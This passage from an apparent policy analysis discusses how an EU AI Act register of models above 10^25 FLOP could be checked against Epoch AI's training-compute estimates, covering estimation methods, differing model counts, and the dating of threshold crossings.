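The ranges for the list and the bands cover 90 per cent of models, if models are spread evenly across sizes as in Kumar and Manning's data. The range for the notified figure is the whole margin that the Guidelines allow. If the Commission recorded when a company first had a model in each tenfold band, researchers would also know when the company crossed 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. The bands would reveal much less to competitors than a figure to two significant digits.

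After compute, the most useful facts in an entry would be the months in which training began and ended. Researchers would no longer need to guess how long a model had waited for release or listing. They could also see whether training runs were getting longer, which Epoch AI now has to work out from scattered disclosures. Dates matter less than compute because the release date is usually public already and is a rough substitute. Using it might introduce an error of a factor of 1.5 or 2, far less than the error from having no compute figure.

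The AI Office could get these dates without asking providers for much. Erben and colleagues proposed that providers notify it in stages: when they allocate the compute, when training is complete, and when the model is finished. Their study gives inconsistent estimates of when the earliest notice should arrive, from a few days to four weeks before training. The difference hardly matters for measuring growth, because if compute grows fivefold a year, four weeks changes an estimate by about 13 per cent. The notice that training is complete would be more useful to researchers than the first one, because the provider would then know the actual compute instead of forecasting it.

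Stating the legal ground for each entry would take a few words and reveal almost no secrets. If an entry gives no compute figure, researchers need the legal ground to know whether 10^25 FLOP is a true minimum for that model. It ranks third only because nearly all early entries would probably be listed under the compute presumption, so leaving it out would mislead people about few models. It would become as important as the dates if the Commission began to designate many smaller models for their capabilities.

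An entry that identified a model's version would state which pre-training run the model comes from and which other products share that run. This would make counts comparable over time and let researchers match the list with Epoch AI's database. It would help least with estimating the largest amount of compute anyone has used, because a second product from the same run doesn't change that figure. Outsiders can also sometimes tell from product announcements which products share a run. But if a company says little about how its models are related, a published link between two entries could show that an apparent second large training run never took place.

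## Checking the list against independent compute estimates

Until the Commission publishes compute figures, anyone looking for a listed model's training compute will have to use other sources, most often Epoch AI. It estimates compute from public information and labels each estimate by how reliable it is. An entry on the EU list would be more useful for some of these estimates than for others.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

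Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the estimates, lists five ways to get a figure for training compute. The developer may have reported it. If not, outsiders can count operations from the architecture and data, or multiply the number of chips by their speed and the training time, as in the Commission's annex. They can also work backwards from the training cost, or infer compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standardised tests of ability.

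Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that analysts count operations when they can, because the hardware method usually requires them to assume a utilisation rate. Estimates from cost require an assumed price. For Mistral Large, a model from the French developer Mistral, Epoch AI combined the known cost of training with a cloud company's rental rates and got 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If Mistral had paid 15 per cent more for its chips, the estimate would fall below the threshold.

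For the benchmark method, analysts collect the scores of models whose training compute they know and fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. They then find the compute at which each curve matches the score of the model with undisclosed compute, and take the median of these estimates. Newer algorithms get better scores from the same compute, so Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

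To test the method, the analysts held back models with known compute and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The true figure is 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it.

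The method doesn't work for reasoning models, which spend extra compute working through a problem before they answer, so their scores are a weaker guide to training compute. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3. Epoch listed these two because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough hardware for a run of that size. Three of the other six are video generators. Users preferred their output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train, and their developers had more computing resources.

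The database has three confidence labels, each of which stands for a 90 per cent interval:

| Label | Interval around the estimate | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 each way | A technical paper that gives the number of chips and the days of training |
| Likely | A factor of 10 each way | A detailed leak, or the size of a data centre |
| Speculative | A factor of about 30 each way | Comparison with models of similar ability |

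These intervals are only a rough guide. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate. If the interval were a factor of 30 either side of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4 would have a 36 per cent chance of being below the EU threshold, which few people who follow the subject would believe. Each label also describes the most uncertain of three values (training compute, number of parameters and dataset size), so it can exaggerate the uncertainty about compute. A range for the individual model is better where there is one. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI gives 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26.

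### The latest estimates

In September 2026, Epoch AI still named xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This estimate is uncertain because the analysts started from what they knew about Grok-3 and assumed how far xAI had scaled up from it, relying largely on public statements that Epoch AI calls "often vague". They arrived at 246 million hours of H100 time. At a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, that is 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP, so the published figure implies a utilisation of about 56 per cent. The usual 30 to 50 per cent would give 2.7 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI might have done some of the work in 8-bit numbers, which would explain the gap. All of these totals are far above the EU threshold.

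The training compute of OpenAI's models is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke the pattern of ever larger runs. Until about September 2024, most developers used around a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the work on a model after its main run. New reasoning techniques then made post-training so effective that developers could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI could have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken time and experiments it couldn't spare while Anthropic led in coding. Epoch AI expected the next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Its comparison covered only final training runs, and it thought OpenAI had probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 once experiments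 were included.

Extrapolating from earlier GPT releases would have given a badly wrong estimate of GPT-5's pre-training compute. Each release was about a hundred times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5's pre-training would have used 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI had kept to that pattern.

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, inferred from benchmarks. The article on GPT-5 uses an illustrative pre-training cost of $200 million. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million, or about a dollar per 10^18 FLOP. At that price, $200 million would pay for 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about three times the listed figure. In the same illustration, a model trained with the new techniques needs only $22 million of training to perform equally well, or about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. So a very capable model could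 be much closer to the EU threshold than its reputation suggests.

Searches up to 4 December 2026 found no Epoch AI analysis that estimated the training compute of a closed frontier model released that year, although Epoch AI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on real work tasks in November. *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's index of its work on the subject, lists no such title between late April and late November. If the compute used in the largest training runs had kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Outsiders can't currently confirm or rule that out from estimates of individual models.

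All 33 models with published estimates or justifications date from before August 2025, so those already on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Newer models have no grace period, but few independent figures for them are available to compare with the EU list.

### Why published counts differ

Epoch AI counted 33 models in mid-2025. At least a dozen of them had been released by the end of June 2024, before the AI Act entered into force. Twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them. The Commission said in spring 2025 that "a handful" of companies had such models, which looks low compared with 12, although some of the 12 may not have offered their models in the EU.

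Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold*, a trade blog post from April 2026, gave a much smaller count. It reported that 12 notable models had passed 10^25 FLOP and credited a "Frontier Compute Report" by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's index, which goes back to 22 April 2026, lists no report of that name. The post also describes 12 as a significant increase since late 2025, which can't be right if the count had already reached 33 in the summer of 2025.

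Epoch AI's "notable" label, which it gives to 1,128 of the 3,731 models in its database, probably does not explain the difference, because practically every model above the EU threshold should have qualified for it. A model needs to meet only one of several criteria. One of those in Epoch AI's *Inclusion* is a cost of more than $1 million or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. With Grok 4 as the most expensive model, the minimum is about $4.9 million. At Grok 4's price per operation, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million.

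Stricter filters would shrink the count, but none obviously gives 12. For example, nine of the 33 estimates are labelled "high-precision". Only the number of developers is exactly 12, so the blog may have reported 12 companies as 12 models, though this is a guess. Either way, 12 is not a usable count of models above the threshold.

Even the count of 33 would not match a complete EU list. Epoch AI includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training at the time of the estimate, but the EU list would probably leave out a model that had not reached the market.

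### What a listing adds to an estimate

Suppose an outside estimate has a 90 per cent interval of a factor of three each way. If the errors are log-normal, they form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of log10(3) ÷ 1.645, or about 0.29. An entry under the compute presumption rules out the part of the curve below 10^25 FLOP. When the estimate is exactly 10^25, the upper half of the curve remains. The median of that half is the 75th percentile of the original curve, 0.674 standard deviations above its centre:

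10^25 × 10^(0.674 × 0.29) ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The same calculation works for other starting points and for wider intervals:

| Estimate before listing (FLOP) | Chance it was above 10^25, factor of 3 | Median after listing, factor of 3 | Chance it was above 10^25, factor of 30 | Median after listing, factor of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 15% | 1.3 × 10^25 | 37% | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 1 × 10^25 | 50% | 1.6 × 10^25 | 50% | 4.0 × 10^25 |
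| 3 × 10^25 | 95% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 70% | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| 5 × 10^26 | Almost 100% | 5.0 × 10^26 | 97% | 5.4 × 10^26 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is close to the third row, with a factor-of-three range around 3.4 × 10^25. Even the bottom of that range is above the threshold, so a listing would barely change the estimate, and it would make no meaningful difference for Grok 4.

A listing helps most when the compute estimate is low or very uncertain. But the columns for a factor of 30 probably overstate the effect, because a log-normal curve gives some probability to training runs too large for a small company's chips. Analysts who know roughly how much hardware a company has should cut off the top of the curve as well as the bottom.

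The cutoff at 10^25 is also less sharp than the calculation assumes. A provider's count can be 30 per cent too high, so a few listed models may be slightly below the threshold. Conversely, if models just above the threshold are often granted exceptions, the remaining models will tend to have used more compute than the table suggests.

### Testing estimates near the threshold

Of the 25 numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list, 14 are no higher than 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The 22 models that the analysts couldn't rule out include two video generators, Kling and Seedance. An official answer would be useful for both groups.

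Several entries together could reveal a bias in the estimation method, whereas a single entry would correct only one estimate. Suppose the analysts had given each of the 22 doubtful models a 20 per cent chance of being above the threshold. They should then expect four or five to appear on the list. If twelve did, an error common to many of the estimates would be a likelier explanation than chance, since the estimates rely on the same few methods.

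When an Epoch AI estimate disagrees with the list, the estimate might not be wrong, because Epoch AI and the Commission count compute slightly differently. The Commission includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, while Epoch AI treats it as an open question how much of that compute belongs in a model's total. A model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's count could correctly be above 10^25 by the Commission's. Researchers would have to allow for this difference before adjusting their curves.

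Absence is much weaker evidence than presence. A model above the threshold may be missing because its developer doesn't offer it in the EU, because the Commission accepted an exception, because the provider notified late or not at all, or because the Commission hasn't published the entry yet. Write *p* for the chance that the model was above the threshold before anyone looked at the list, and *m* for the share of models above the threshold that are missing. Models below it are nearly always absent, so:

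chance of being above, given absence = *p* × *m* ÷ (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*)

If the list omits three in ten models above the threshold, a model initially thought 50 per cent likely to exceed the threshold still has a 23 per cent chance of doing so after the researcher fails to find it on the list. A model that began at 95 per cent falls only to 85 per cent. If Grok 4 were absent, that would be evidence about its legal status or the Commission's paperwork, not its compute.

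Models near the threshold are most likely to be missing from the list because their providers won exceptions, which are easiest to get there. The share of models above the threshold that are missing, *m*, is therefore highest among the models whose estimates researchers would most like to test. If *m* were six in ten, a model with an even chance of being above the threshold before the list was checked would still have a 38 per cent chance if it was absent. Someone who took absence to mean that a model was below the threshold would conclude that good estimates were too high, and would lower the rest to match.

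### Finding models that trackers missed

Epoch AI searched thoroughly for large models at seven companies that it knew had enough hardware to train them: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It checked other developers more briefly, and looked for unfamiliar names on benchmark leaderboards, including Chinese ones, and among the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. This search could easily miss a model that was on no leaderboard and had private weights, typically one built for a single industry and sold to a few business customers. The developer would still have to notify the Commission if it sold the model in the EU.

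Trackers will probably miss more models above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold as the largest training runs grow. In May 2025, Epoch AI reported at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 counted as notable, and warned that its projections would cover only a fraction of models trained with a thousandth or less of the compute of the largest run. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, the EU threshold would be a thousandth of it around the middle of 2027.

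The notability rule is another reason the EU list could add more to public knowledge in 2028 than it would have in 2025. According to Epoch AI, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million, so once the most expensive model costs more than about $1 billion, a new model of that size falls below 1 per cent of the record and no longer qualifies as notable on cost. An unchanged EU threshold would still cover these models.

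The list probably omits models that developers don't offer in the EU. A model that a Chinese company offers only in China would be missing, although trackers can already find large Chinese models through leaderboards. Metabrain, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco with an estimated training compute of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would also be missing if Aramco never offered it in the EU. So even if every entry on the list matched a record in the database, that wouldn't show that trackers had found every large model in the world.

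An unfamiliar name on the list may not represent a new large training run. It may be a product built on a run that trackers have already recorded, a modified version of another company's model, or a model that the Commission designated for its capabilities. Before adding a new large run to a database, a researcher would want to know the legal ground for listing the model and look for signs of a parent model, such as an identical architecture or a licence that names one.

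### Dating crossings

For a model that is already on sale, the release date shows that training had passed the threshold by then. An entry that appears three months later only confirms that the model belongs in the group and doesn't give a better date. Epoch AI notes that its own data also lags, since developers usually announce a model some time after they train it.

Outside estimates can help fill in the missing months. The 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4 would take 51 days on 200,000 chips or 102 days on 100,000. At a constant rate, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP after one or two days, respectively. An analyst who knew when xAI finished training could therefore place the crossing about 50 or 100 days before that date, with almost all the remaining uncertainty coming from the number of chips.

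Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated the monthly capacity of the largest data centre in December 2025. Twenty runs of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP a month is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP a day, so a training run that used the whole site would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 17 hours. For a run on this scale, an analyst mainly needs the start date to work out when it crossed the threshold, and neither the model's release date nor its listing date provides that.

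Late notification and delayed publication both make a crossing look more recent than it was, and outsiders could not tell the two apart because the notification date is confidential. If the Commission instead listed a model before its release, based on an early notification, the provider might not have started the training run, and the listing date would come before the crossing. In both cases, researchers could take the release date as the latest possible crossing date and shift it back by the estimated length of the run and the testing that followed.
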